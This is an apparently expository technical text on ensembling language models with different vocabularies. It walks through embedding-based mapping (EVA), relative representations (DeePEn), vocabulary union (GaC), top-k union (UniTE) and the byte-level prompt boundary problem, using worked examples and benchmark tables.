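In the James example, suppose model A has the larger vocabulary and is the pivot. Model B gives 0.60 to " Jam" and 0.30 to " John", and both tokens match themselves with a score of 0.9. If " Jam" has no other match, the average is 0.25 for " James", 0.28 for " Jam" and 0.335 for " John", so the ensemble wrongly picks " John". But B uses " Jam" to write "James", so its embedding may also resemble that of A's " James". A score of 0.4 for that pair would raise " James" to 0.37, the highest average. Matching by spelling would miss this pair because it matches " Jam" only to the identical token. Matching by embedding can also introduce errors, since first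 names resemble one another and some of the probability of " John" may go to " William".

### The filter

EVA also drops models whose predictions differ too much from the others'. It keeps a model only if that model's most likely token, after mapping, is among the $n$ most likely tokens of at least one other model. In an example from Xu and colleagues, three models' most likely tokens are " Des", " Typ" and "und", and the plain average picks " Typ". With $n=3$, the filter drops the first model because " Des" is not among the top three tokens of either other model. Without the probability that the first model gave to " Typ", the average picks "und", which is correct.

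The filter can also drop the pivot. With only two models, the ensemble may follow only one of them. If neither model's first choice passes the filter, the published formula divides 0 by 0.

### How much the filter contributes

Xu and colleagues tested EVA on seven chat models of about 7 billion parameters, using the best four for each task. The next table compares two settings of the filter with the best single model. The last column gives the best result from three methods that choose or merge finished answers. AddSub and ASDiv consist of arithmetic word problems like those in GSM8K, and in E2E the models write restaurant descriptions from given facts.

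| Task | Best single model | EVA, loose filter (n = 40) | EVA, strict filter (n = 3) | Best method using finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.30 | 31.39 | 42.91 | 39.58 |
| AddSub | 62.39 | 58.72 | 64.22 | 58.72 |
| ASDiv | 60.52 | 61.33 | 65.05 | 62.62 |
| NQ | 28.59 | 30.86 | 30.64 | 32.19 |
| TriviaQA | 62.77 | 64.59 | 64.29 | 63.75 |
| Chinese to English | 29.18 | 31.16 | 31.13 | 30.72 |
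| English to Chinese | 30.59 | 32.68 | 32.64 | 31.29 |
| E2E | 41.11 | 42.62 | 41.98 | 43.62 |

The gain of 10.61 points on GSM8K is by far the largest, and it depends on the filter. With the loose filter, EVA scored slightly below the best single model. The score rose as the filter became stricter, from 31.54 at $n=20$ to 35.03 at $n=10$, 37.30 at $n=5$ and 42.91 at $n=3$. On the five tasks without arithmetic, EVA gained about 1 to 2 points whether the filter was loose or strict, so these smaller gains are better evidence that the mapping itself helps.

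The other arithmetic results are less impressive than they look. The AddSub scores are all multiples of 1/109, so the test set evidently had 109 problems, and EVA's gain there is two more correct answers. Xu and colleagues also chose $n=3$ for reasoning and $n=40$ for translation and E2E, apparently after trying several values on the same tasks, which may have inflated the scores somewhat.

They attribute the filter's effect to differences between the tasks. A translation leaves little room for choice, so the models mostly predict similar tokens. A word problem has many valid solutions, and averaging a step from one with a step from another can produce a mixture that fits neither. To check this, they measured how much a model's most likely tokens differ in spelling from its top prediction, at 10,000 positions in each dataset. The tokens differed more on GSM8K than on the translation task.

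Errors in the mapping may be another reason. In a check by hand, Xu and colleagues took 300 tokens from each task and compared the model's top token before and after the mapping. On average 94.88% were correct. The share was 99.33% on NQ and 98.00% on TriviaQA, but 93.00% on GSM8K and AddSub and only 90.67% on ASDiv. They sorted the errors into three types:

- shifts in meaning, such as "research" to "study" (0.62% on average)
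- swapped function words, such as "of" to "in" (0.71%)
- plainly wrong matches, such as an opening bracket to "H" (3.79%)

Plainly wrong matches made up 6% to 8% of the sample on the arithmetic tasks, and at most about 3% on the others. At the GSM8K rate, a 100-token solution would contain about seven wrong first choices from each mapped model. A wrongly mapped first choice is unlikely to be among the other models' top three, so the strict filter would remove many of these errors along with genuine disagreements. The experiments do not separate the effect of removing errors from the effect of removing disagreements.

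The bracket example also shows that ignoring exact matches can cause errors. Nearly every vocabulary has an opening bracket, so matching by text would have mapped it correctly. Numbers may have a similar problem. Digits occur in much the same contexts, so their embeddings are probably similar, and a table with up to ten matches per token could move some probability from "7" to "8". This would seldom matter in a translation, but a single wrong digit makes the answer to a calculation wrong.

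### Comparing tokens without a map

DeePEn (short for "Deep Parallel Ensemble") avoids fitting a map by using relative representations, an idea that Moschella and colleagues published in 2023. A relative representation describes each item by its similarity to a fixed set of reference items, or anchors. In the example with " king" and " queen", the token " monarch" has a cosine of 0.96 with " king" and 0.94 with " queen". Rotating all three embeddings by a quarter turn changes their coordinates but not these cosines. Two models whose embeddings differ only by a rotation would therefore give the same description of every token. The description has one number per anchor, so the models' embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions.

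Huang and colleagues use all shared tokens as anchors, and average the predictions in four steps:

1. For each token $i$ in a model's vocabulary, compute its cosine with every anchor $a_1,\dots,a_m$. This gives the row $R_i = (\cos(e_i,e_{a_1}),\dots,\cos(e_i,e_{a_m}))$.
2. Apply softmax to each row, so that its numbers add up to 1. The result is a matrix $\hat R$ for each model.
3. At each step of generation, multiply every model's next-token distribution $p$ by its matrix to get $r = p\hat R$, and take the weighted average $\bar r$ of these vectors.
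4. Find a distribution over the pivot's vocabulary whose own relative representation is close to $\bar r$, and pick its highest entry as the next token.

The first two steps happen once, before generation. Step 2 applies a softmax because many tokens are not close to any others. In the two models that Huang and colleagues examined, more than 30% of tokens had a cosine below 0.3 even with their nearest neighbour. The raw cosines of such a token are all near zero, so without the softmax its probability would almost disappear in step 3. An ensemble of two models scored 63.61 on the MMLU development set with the softmax and 60.73 without it, while the best single model scored 61.19.

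The softmax also makes all tokens look more alike. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so after the softmax no number in a row can be more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times another. Suppose the anchors are the 24,184 tokens that Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B share. A token with a cosine of 1 to its own anchor and about 0 to the rest then gets a weight of about 1 in 9,000 on its own anchor and 1 in 24,000 on each of the others. The row still contains the information that identifies the token, but in small differences between its numbers.

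### Returning to the pivot's vocabulary

Step 4 has no simple formula, so DeePEn searches for an answer. It starts from the pivot's own prediction and changes it in small steps that reduce the mismatch:

$$p^{(s+1)} = p^{(s)} - \eta\,\frac{\partial\,\ell(p^{(s)}\hat R,\ \bar r)}{\partial p^{(s)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\eta$ is the step size. Huang and colleagues stop after five steps. The published formula can produce negative numbers or numbers that do not add up to 1. This does not matter for picking the highest entry, but random sampling would need a correction.

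The argument for the method assumes that a token has the same relative representation in every model. Huang and colleagues tested this by measuring the cosine between a token's representations in two models. The result was about 0.75 both for two Llama 2 models with the same vocabulary and for Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, so a different vocabulary did not make the agreement worse. But a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, so the representations are only approximately the same, even within one family of models.

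Even if invariance were perfect, a relative representation could not be mapped back to a unique distribution, because many distributions can share the same one. Skywork-13B has 65,519 tokens, of which it shares 41,204 with InternLM-20B. If Skywork is the pivot, the search has to find 65,519 probabilities from 41,204 numbers, and infinitely many solutions fit equally well. Much information is missing even when every pivot token is an anchor, because a prediction's relative representation before the softmax depends only on the average of the tokens' embeddings (scaled to equal length), weighted by their probabilities. A prediction split between " Monday" and " Wednesday" could look much like one that favours " Tuesday".

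The search starts from the pivot's own prediction and takes only five small steps, so its answer stays near that prediction and the pivot has more influence than its nominal weight. This probably also protects DeePEn from absurd results, because a token to which the pivot gives almost no probability is unlikely to win, even if it would fit the average well.

Two experiments support this reading. Huang and colleagues found that more search steps brought the result closer to the average, though never all the way, but accuracy rose at first and then fell. They suggest that the later steps change all tokens about equally and so disturb the likely ones.

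They also combined LLaMA 13B and Llama 2 7B, which share a vocabulary, so their predictions can be averaged directly. A perfect method would give the same result as this plain averaging, whichever model is the pivot.

| MMLU test set | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B alone | 43.70 |
| Llama 2 7B alone | 42.99 |
| Plain averaging | 45.01 |
| DeePEn, LLaMA 13B as pivot | 44.22 |
| DeePEn, Llama 2 7B as pivot | 45.31 |

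One DeePEn result is above plain averaging and the other is below it, and the two are about a point apart. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the incomplete search, which in effect gives the models unequal weights, such as 0.6 and 0.4. The scores are close enough to show that the method approximates averaging on multiple-choice questions, but they don't show whether it would over a long text.

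### What DeePEn gained

The main results use the same six models and benchmarks as the test of MinED. The table compares DeePEn, with equal weights, with a much simpler method in which four models answer separately. That method takes the answer most models gave on the first four benchmarks, and the answer most similar to the other answers on TriviaQA and NQ.

| Benchmark | Best single model | DeePEn, two models | DeePEn, four models | Separate answers, four models |
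|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.25 | 64.68 (+1.43) | 65.09 (+1.84) | 64.88 (+1.63) |
| ARC-C | 75.81 | 77.52 (+1.71) | 78.70 (+2.89) | 78.41 (+2.60) |
| PIQA | 76.15 | 78.87 (+2.72) | 77.15 (+1.00) | 76.82 (+0.67) |
| GSM8K | 53.90 | 55.42 (+1.52) | 56.18 (+2.28) | 63.15 (+9.25) |
| TriviaQA | 74.32 | 75.90 (+1.58) | 75.74 (+1.42) | 74.32 (+0.00) |
| NQ | 28.67 | 30.17 (+1.50) | 31.55 (+2.88) | 30.28 (+1.61) |

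DeePEn improved on the best single model in all twelve cases, by 1 to 3 points, with none of the collapses seen with MinED. It also produced the correct answers "Massachusetts" and "Sunset Boulevard" where MinED produced broken words. But on GSM8K, voting on the models' separate answers gained four times as much as DeePEn. Adding the vote to a DeePEn variant that gives better models more weight raised the GSM8K score from 56.25 to 65.25.

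Adding more models did not always help. On PIQA, the weighted variant's score rose from 76.15 for Yi-6B alone to 80.26 with five models, then fell to 79.76 with nine. On the NQ development set, Llama 2 13B scored 29.06 alone and 30.65 with Mistral-7B. Combining it with Yi-6B, which scored just 19.25 alone, lowered the score only to 28.01.

Huang and colleagues call DeePEn training-free because the models need no training, but its step size $\eta$ needs tuning. They chose it separately for each benchmark from six values between 0.05 and 0.30. On the MMLU development set, the gain ranged from 1.31 to 2.42 points depending on the step size. A value tuned for one task can work poorly on another. For Llama 2 13B and Mistral-7B on ARC-C, a step size tuned on ARC-C itself gave 74.19, while one tuned on TriviaQA gave 69.32. Mistral alone scored 73.33 in the main results, so it outperformed the ensemble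 tuned on TriviaQA. This sensitivity is a serious weakness for open-ended use, where no single benchmark represents the task.

One experiment combined models of very different sizes. NLLB-600M is a translation model with 600 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues measured the quality of translations between English, German and Romanian:

| Translation | Llama 2 13B | NLLB-600M | DeePEn |
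|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 30.60 | 32.30 | 33.34 |
| German to English | 42.27 | 41.49 | 43.70 |
| English to Romanian | 30.83 | 31.91 | 32.95 |
| Romanian to English | 39.99 | 42.39 | 42.84 |

The ensemble beat both models in every direction, so a small specialist can improve a much larger model across different vocabularies. But in three of the four directions the small model was the better translator, and the ensemble gained only 0.45 to 1.04 points over it. The experiment also averages two models' predictions, whereas proxy-tuning subtracts an untuned model's predictions from a tuned model's.

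### Later tests

Zeng and colleagues also included EVA in their later test on newer models. SAMSum is a set of dialogues to summarize.

| Benchmark | Best single model | EVA, two models | EVA, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.69 | 82.09 | 83.02 |
| PIQA | 86.91 | 87.81 | 87.43 |
| SAMSum | 50.05 | 48.16 | 47.83 |
| TriviaQA | 72.13 | 73.47 | 73.02 |
| NQ | 28.92 | 30.00 | 29.09 |
| MMLU | 71.27 | 70.62 | 71.07 |
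| Average | 65.33 | 65.36 | 65.24 |

In this test, EVA had a higher average than the other three mapping methods, which match tokens by their text. With three models, it scored about 6 points higher than MinED. Zeng and colleagues' correction for wrong matches helped MinED most but added only 0.51 points to EVA's three-model average, which suggests that EVA had fewer harmful mismatches to correct. This supports using embeddings rather than edit distance.

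Zeng and colleagues' comparison does not support the large gains reported in the original EVA paper. On average, EVA did no better than using the best single model for each benchmark, and its 10-point gain on GSM8K shrank to at most a third of a point. The best of the newer models solves over 80% of the GSM8K problems on its own, which leaves less room for improvement. Zeng and colleagues may also have left out EVA's filter, since their general formula for all four methods drops no model. They ran DeePEn on only three of the benchmarks, where its average was also no higher than that of the best single models.

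They also found that EVA mapped OpenChat's token "equation" to InternLM's "align". The two words have little in common in ordinary English, but both name environments in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematical papers, where they appear after the same command. Their embeddings are probably similar for that reason. The match is tolerable in LaTeX code but wrong in almost any other text.

A better fit would not remove this kind of error, because EVA fixes its table and DeePEn fixes its matrices before processing any text. Model B's " Jam" starts a name after "King" and means a food after "strawberry", but the table has only one row for it.

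## Can the vocabularies be merged, in full or only for the likeliest tokens?

MinED, EVA and DeePEn all translate one model's tokens into another's, and all three make mistakes when a token has no good counterpart. Merging the vocabularies avoids translation by putting all the models' tokens in one longer list, where each token stands only for itself. GaC, from 2024, merges the complete vocabularies. UniTE, from later that year, merges only the most likely tokens at each step.

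### GaC: one list for all tokens

GaC is named for treating the generation of each token as a classification, with the tokens as labels. An image classifier gives a probability to each of a fixed set of labels, and averaging several classifiers is an old way to improve accuracy. Yu and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that score 78.55% and 78.71% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 80.20% when averaged. Language models with different vocabularies have different sets of labels, so GaC gives them a common set.

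Let $V^1,\dots,V^n$ be the models' vocabularies. Before generation starts, the program forms their union,

$$V^U = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} V^i$$

and builds a matrix $M^i$ for each model, with a row for every token in that model's vocabulary and a column for every token in the union. An entry is 1 if its row and column stand for the same token, and 0 otherwise. The ensemble then repeats four steps:

1. Each model computes its next-token distribution $p^i$ from its own token sequence.
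2. The program maps the distributions to the union and averages them:

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p^i M^i$$

3. It picks a token $x$ using the probabilities in $q$.
4. Each model's tokenizer re-encodes $x$, and the program appends the result to that model's sequence.

Suppose the two models from the James example had only three tokens each: " James", " John" and " Jam" in model A, and " John", " Jam" and "es" in model B. The union would have four tokens, and B's matrix would be:

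| | " James" | " John" | " Jam" | "es" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " John" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| " Jam" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "es" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row contains exactly one 1, so the multiplication only moves each probability to a new position, and $q$ adds up to 1 without rescaling. The union for Llama 3 and Qwen2 has 170,336 entries, the sum of the two vocabulary sizes minus the 109,566 tokens they share.

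The program still has to match tokens that are the same. If it compares the raw entries, differing space markers can make it list " car" twice and never add the two models' probabilities for it. *TokSuite* (2025), which studies how the choice of tokenizer affects a model, builds a union vocabulary that avoids this. It accounts for each tokenizer's space markers, compares tokens by their bytes, and gives all start-of-text markers a single entry. An ensemble should also give all end-of-text markers a single entry, or the models' probabilities for stopping will not be added together.

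Averaging at every step can stop an error before the rest of the answer builds on it. Yu and colleagues asked two models, OpenChat and SOLAR, which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Separately, OpenChat chose 9.11 and SOLAR chose 9.9. After the ensemble wrote "9.", OpenChat gave "1" a probability of 0.689, while SOLAR gave "9" a probability that rounds to 1. The average favoured "9", and the ensemble answered that 9.9 is bigger.

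### When a model lacks the token

In B's matrix, the column for " James" contains only zeros, so B contributes nothing to that token, even though it would very probably write the same name in two pieces. In the full James example, GaC therefore makes the same mistake as MinED and picks " John", which has an average of 0.35, ahead of " Jam" with 0.31 and " James" with 0.25.

The zeros also limit how high a token's average probability can be. If $n$ models have equal weights, a token that only one of them has cannot average above $1/n$, while a token that all of them have can reach 1. Short pieces are more likely than long words to be in every vocabulary, so GaC is probably biased towards them, and more so as the number of models grows. Choosing a short piece can then force a model to continue from a split that its own tokenizer would not make.

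Yu and colleagues argue that such conflicts can usually be ignored, because their models split more than 90% of 5,000 common English words identically. When two models split a word the same way, both give probability to the same first token and the average works as intended. But when Yun and colleagues ran this test on newer models, the pairs formed from InternLM3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B agreed on only 40% to 60% of the words, whereas Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B agreed on more than 99%. Whether the conflicts can be ignored therefore depends on the pair of models. The test requires only the tokenizers, so anyone planning an ensemble can run it beforehand.

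Yun and colleagues also propose a fix for a divided average. If no token reaches 0.5, they take each token with an average above 0.1 and add the probabilities of all longer tokens that begin with it. In the James example, " Jam" would gain the 0.25 of " James" and be chosen with 0.56. One designated model then writes the rest of the word alone. This works if the designated model is B, which normally continues " Jam" with "es", but A would have to continue from a split it doesn't normally use.

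### How much GaC gained

Yu and colleagues first tested how many models to combine, adding them in order of their MMLU scores:

| Models | MMLU | Change from the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B alone | 67.20 | |
| with Phi-3-mini (67.11 alone) | 69.91 | +2.71 |
| with OpenChat as well (64.53 alone) | 70.40 | +3.20 |
| with SOLAR as well (64.48 alone) | 70.01 | +2.81 |

Most of the gain came from adding the second model, which was almost exactly as good as the first. Adding OpenChat gained another half a point, but adding SOLAR, which was about as good as OpenChat, lost most of that half point. In a separate test, giving better models more weight made no significant difference. Zeng and colleagues later added a third model to GaC, with similarly mixed results. Scores rose on GSM8K, PIQA and MMLU but fell on SAMSum, TriviaQA and NQ.

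In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues combined pairs of the strongest open models available at successive dates, excluding those with more than 100 billion parameters. The scores are averages over MMLU, GSM8K, Big-Bench Hard, TriviaQA and NQ. The fourth column, calculated from the published scores, shows the average from using the better of the two models on each benchmark.

| Date | Models | Best single model | Better model on each benchmark | GaC | Gain over the best single model |
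|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Yi-34B, Mixtral-8x7B | 59.69 | 60.66 | 61.56 | +3.13% |
| February 2024 | Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B | 60.55 | 62.36 | 62.77 | +3.65% |
| February 2024 | Qwen1.5-72B, Mixtral-8x7B | 60.55 | 64.37 | 63.26 | +4.47% |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5-72B | 68.30 | 68.30 | 67.98 | −0.47% |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B, Llama 3 70B | 68.30 | 69.91 | 71.08 | +4.06% |

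The gains of 3.13% to 4.47% are relative and amount to about 1.9 to 2.8 points. Part of the gain comes from combining models that are good at different things. The ensemble with the largest relative gain, Qwen1.5-72B and Mixtral, scored 75.76 on GSM8K, while Qwen alone scored 83.33. The ensemble's average rose mainly because Mixtral is much better than Qwen at trivia questions. Someone who knew the type of task in advance would have done better by switching between the two models. The June 2024 result is more convincing because that ensemble beat both of its models on all five benchmarks.

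Yu and colleagues attribute the loss in April 2024 to the large difference between Llama 3 70B and the models released before it. They tested this explanation on image classifiers, where the gain from averaging shrank as the accuracy gap grew and eventually became a loss. When they combined only the two best models for each benchmark, the April average rose to 69.38, above that of Llama 3 70B alone.

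### UniTE: only the likeliest tokens

Yao and colleagues, who presented UniTE at ICLR 2025, object to GaC's zeros because they lower the probability of a word that both models favour. They also argue that combining entire vocabularies wastes computation and may add noise, since the next token is nearly always one of the few most likely candidates.

UniTE is short for "union top-k ensembling". At each step the program takes the $k$ likeliest tokens of each model, usually ten, and joins the lists. For Llama 3 and Qwen2, the joined list has 14.4 tokens on average, which means that five or six of the ten are usually the same. Every model then needs a probability for every candidate on the joined list:

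1. If the candidate is among the model's own top $k$ tokens, it keeps its probability.
2. If it is elsewhere in the model's vocabulary, the program looks up its probability.
3. If it is not in the vocabulary, the model's tokenizer splits it, and the program uses the probability of the first piece.

The program rescales each model's numbers, averages them and picks the candidate with the highest average. With $k=2$, the James example has three candidates. For the UniTE column, the program divides each model's three numbers by their sum before averaging.

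| Candidate | Model A | Model B | UniTE | GaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " James" | 0.50 | 0.60 (from " Jam") | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| " John" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| " Jam" | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

UniTE correctly picks " James". The borrowed 0.60 is here close to model B's probability for the whole name, which is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. But the 0.60 now counts for both " James" and " Jam", so B's probabilities add up to 1.5, and rescaling them reduces the one for " John" from 0.30 to 0.20.

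The third rule ignores whatever follows the first piece. Suppose model A also has a token " Jamaica", which has a probability of 0.01 and is among the candidates. B splits it into " Jam" and "aica", so " Jamaica" also gets 0.60 from B, although B would hardly ever continue "King" that way. Its average before rescaling is 0.305, close to the 0.35 of " John". Because " James" and " Jamaica" get the same number from B, only A's probabilities determine which of the two ranks higher. To get B's exact probability for the whole name, the program would have to run B again with " Jam" appended.

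Splitting a fragment by itself can also add an unwanted space, because some tokenizers put a space at the start of any text they encode. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, an ensemble of OpenChat and InternLM2.5 had written "epineph", the beginning of "epinephrine". InternLM2.5's next token was "rine", but the program mapped it to an "r" with a leading space in OpenChat's vocabulary, and the ensemble wrote "epineph rine". Zeng and colleagues do not say which method produced this error, but UniTE's third rule could produce it.

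In tests by Zeng and colleagues, GaC and UniTE had identical scores on MMLU with two models and with three. The answers on MMLU are probably single letters, so the third rule would not apply. On TriviaQA, UniTE scored lower than GaC, with 70.93 against 73.67 for two models and 64.90 against 71.07 for three. Using the probability of the first piece may therefore work worse than leaving the zeros in place, although Yao and colleagues got better results with UniTE than with GaC in their own tests.

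### Rescaling and the choice of a token

The formula for rescaling in UniTE is

$$\hat P^i_{\text{norm}} = \text{softmax}(\hat P^i), \qquad \hat P_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat P^i_{\text{norm}}$$

where $\hat P^i$ contains model $i$'s probabilities for the candidates. Taken literally, the program applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. But Yao and colleagues also plot the models' 15 likeliest tokens, and there they describe applying softmax to the logits.

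The two readings give very different distributions. Softmax over the candidates' logits is the same as dividing their probabilities by the sum, as in the James table. Softmax over probabilities brings the candidates much closer together, because $e$ raised to a power between 0 and 1 is always between 1 and 2.72. If a model gives one of 14 candidates a probability of 0.99, that candidate ends up with only 0.17, and each of the others with about 0.06. In the James example the averages would be 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31.

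The difference seldom matters for greedy decoding, which Yao and colleagues use in their main tests, because " James" still has the highest probability. It would matter for sampling, where a token that both models give almost no probability would have a 6% chance of being picked.

UniTE also makes one model, usually the best performer, the primary model and picks the token from that model's list. If the primary model is A, the program writes " James". If it is B, the program writes " Jam", because that is how the candidate " James" appears in B's list. Model A must then continue from " Jam", which in A's vocabulary normally begins some other word.

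### How many candidates are enough

Yao and colleagues varied $k$ for an ensemble of Mistral-7B and OpenChat on TriviaQA and ARC-C. Raising $k$ from 5 to 10 improved the scores, but raising it further had no effect or lowered them slightly.

Ten tokens from each model are usually enough. Suppose two models have the same vocabulary, and the program averages their probabilities without rescaling. A token outside both top-ten lists has a probability of at most 1/11 in each model, because at least ten other tokens are as likely or likelier. Its average is therefore also at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If either model gives its first choice more than 2/11, or about 0.18, that choice has a higher average. So limiting each list to ten can change the greedy choice only when both models are very uncertain. With $k=5$, the threshold rises from 2/11 to 2/6, or about 0.33, and the probability of a model's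 first choice falls below that more often.

The same calculation gives reason to doubt that unlikely tokens add noise. With greedy decoding, GaC almost never picks them either, so leaving them out saves computation but should rarely change an answer. Any large difference in accuracy between the two methods is more likely to come from the third rule.

The test of $k$ provides little evidence about models with different vocabularies. Mistral and OpenChat share 32,000 tokens, and merging their vocabularies gives only 32,770 entries, so the third rule applied to very few tokens. With less similar vocabularies, a larger $k$ would bring in more candidates like " Jamaica" with borrowed probabilities, and the best $k$ might be lower.

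UniTE is still in use. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, use it to align vocabularies in a method that runs only one randomly chosen model at each step. They write an ensemble with different vocabularies as

$$q = \sum_i \lambda_i\,F_i[p_i]$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a model's weight and $F_i$ maps its distribution to the merged vocabulary. Picking model $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ and then sampling from $F_i[p_i]$ gives each token the same probability as sampling from the average. With GaC this is exact, since $F_i$ is multiplication by $M^i$ and needs no information from other models. UniTE's candidates come from every model's top tokens, so a program that runs only one model cannot compute UniTE's original average exactly.

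### Which models combine well

Yao and colleagues also studied which models are worth combining. On GSM8K, they paired Mistral-7B in turn with Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and OpenChat, with performance gaps of roughly 40%, 25% and 15%. Each ensemble scored higher than the weaker model but lower than the stronger one. A fourth pair, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B, differed by less than 10%, and combining them could improve on both. They concluded that two models should perform within about 10% of each other to be worth combining.

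Differences in architecture seemed to matter less. Qwen1.5-72B uses its whole network for every token, while Mixtral-8x7B uses only part of it. UniTE scored 78.84 on ARC-C with this pair, compared with 73.98 for the better model alone.

The experiment on vocabulary size used pairs of models with similar scores but different vocabulary sizes. In each pair below, the model named first has the larger vocabulary.

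| Benchmark | Models | Better single model | UniTE, larger vocabulary as primary | UniTE, smaller vocabulary as primary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DeepSeek, Mistral | 59.67 | 62.77 | 58.88 |
| PIQA | DeepSeek, Mistral | 80.63 | 81.81 | 81.81 |
| MMLU | DeepSeek, Llama 2 | 49.61 | 48.90 | 48.90 |
| ARC-C | DeepSeek, Llama 2 | 58.73 | 60.16 | 60.16 |
| NQ | Yi, Mistral | 24.25 | 23.28 | 24.76 |
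| ARC-C | Yi, Mistral | 74.49 | 76.54 | 76.54 |

In five of the six rows, UniTE beat the better model with at least one choice of primary model. This fits the view of Yao and colleagues that vocabulary size matters little, though they make an exception for GaC because of its zeros.

The GSM8K and NQ results suggest that the vocabularies matter once a model has to write text. Changing the primary model does not change the average, only which model's tokens the program writes. This made no difference on the multiple-choice tests, but it changed the GSM8K score by almost 4 points and the NQ score by 1.5. The larger vocabulary did better on GSM8K and worse on NQ, so size alone does not explain the effect.

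Models can also answer in different styles. When asked who ruled England in 1616, Llama 3 answered "James I", while Qwen2 wrote a full sentence and then added details about the king's reign. Both answers are correct, but Llama 3 predicts the start of a name where Qwen2 predicts the start of a sentence, so averaging their predictions produces a flat distribution in which no token stands out. Yao and colleagues found that this made it impractical to combine the two models on TriviaQA and NQ, even though they combined well on other tasks.

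Their selection procedure starts with the best model for the task. It then keeps adding the next-best model that performs within 10% of the first and answers in a similar style, until no suitable model remains. As a rough test of style, the longer answers should be no more than twice as long as the shorter ones. They report no experiment comparing this limit with others.

### How well the evidence supports a 10% rule

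The four pairs tested on GSM8K show that a large gap in scores is harmful, but not where the limit lies. In the main results of Yao and colleagues, Llama 3 and Qwen2 are 2 points apart on this benchmark and OpenChat and Mistral are 17 points apart, so the limit could be anywhere in between. Mistral is also in all three unsuccessful pairs, so the failures may be partly due to something particular to that model.

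GaC's results allow a finer comparison. Yu and colleagues published scores for five pairs on five benchmarks, which gives 25 comparisons:

| Gap between the two models | Comparisons | GaC beat the better model |
|---|---|---|
| under 5 points | 12 | 11 |
| 5 to 10 points | 9 | 5 |
| over 10 points | 4 | 0 |

The counts support the general advice, though the 25 comparisons involve only five models and are not independent. The benefit also seems to fade gradually, since the ensemble won only about half the time between 5 and 10 points, where the rule would still recommend combining.

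A small gap does not guarantee a gain either. The next table gives UniTE's GSM8K results from three papers for six pairs of models, each less than 10 points apart.

| Paper | Models | Gap | UniTE compared with the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2-7B | 2.01 | +3.39 |
| Zeng and colleagues | InternLM2.5-7B, OpenChat | 6.34 | −1.43 |
| Yun and colleagues | Qwen2-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.34 | −5.92 |
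| Yun and colleagues | InternLM3-8B, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |
| Yun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 1.36 | −14.78 |
| Yun and colleagues | InternLM3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.67 | −16.75 |

Only one of the six pairs gained, and the largest losses came from pairs less than 2 points apart. The prompts may explain part of the difference between the papers' results. Yao and colleagues showed the models four solved problems before each question, which probably made their answers more alike. Yun and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples.

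The largest loss seems to occur mainly because the tokenizers split text differently. When Yun and colleagues stopped InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 from combining predictions right after a mismatched split, the GSM8K score rose from 75.06 to 91.66, close to the better model's 91.81. The same change accounts for nearly all of this pair's recovery from its 15.2-point loss on MATH500, where their repair for divided averages added only 0.8 points. The two models are 2.4 points apart on MATH500, so the combination would have passed the 10% rule.

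Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 lost almost 6 points on GSM8K although they split more than 99% of common words identically. Numbers may be part of the reason, since a test on common words leaves them out. Llama 3.1's tokenizer puts up to three digits in one token, while Qwen2's gives each digit its own token. Under UniTE's third rule, "140" and "150" therefore both get Qwen2's probability for "1", so Qwen2's prediction cannot help to choose between them, even if only one is the correct result.

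## Can models be combined over bytes or agreed text instead of tokens?

UniTE's difficulty with "140" and "150" would disappear if the models predicted one character at a time. Each model would give a probability to "1" and then, after "1", to "4" and "5".

Every tokenizer's output decodes to bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. There are 256 different bytes, and byte 97 is the letter "a" in every model, so a program can average two models' next-byte distributions entry by entry. But most language models predict tokens, so the program must first compute the next-byte probabilities from the token probabilities.

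### The prompt boundary problem

The obvious way to get next-byte probabilities from a token-based model is to encode the text so far, compute the next-token distribution, and add up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with each byte. This works when the text ends where the tokenizer would end a token. But a program that writes one byte at a time stops inside a word at most steps, and the sums can be badly wrong there.

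"Hello wor" is such a case. OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005 after "Hello wor", compared with 0.03 for " world" after "Hello". Greedy decoding continues the text to "Hello worl,".

Hayase and colleagues call this the prompt boundary problem because it also affects any prompt that ends in the middle of a token. This often happens in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and in programming, where an editor may request a completion halfway through a name. When the researchers cut off solutions to programming problems at random points, a small Qwen3 model completed 56.5% of them correctly with the ordinary encoding and 82.4% with their correction.

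Better training would not help, as *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) shows with a toy language. Its texts contain only the letters A and B, and the vocabulary is "AA", "A" and "B". Suppose that the letter after an A is another A half the time. The tokenizer merges two neighbouring A's into "AA", so the token "A" never has another A after it. A perfectly trained model therefore gives A a probability of 0 after the token "A", although the correct probability after the letter A is 0.5.

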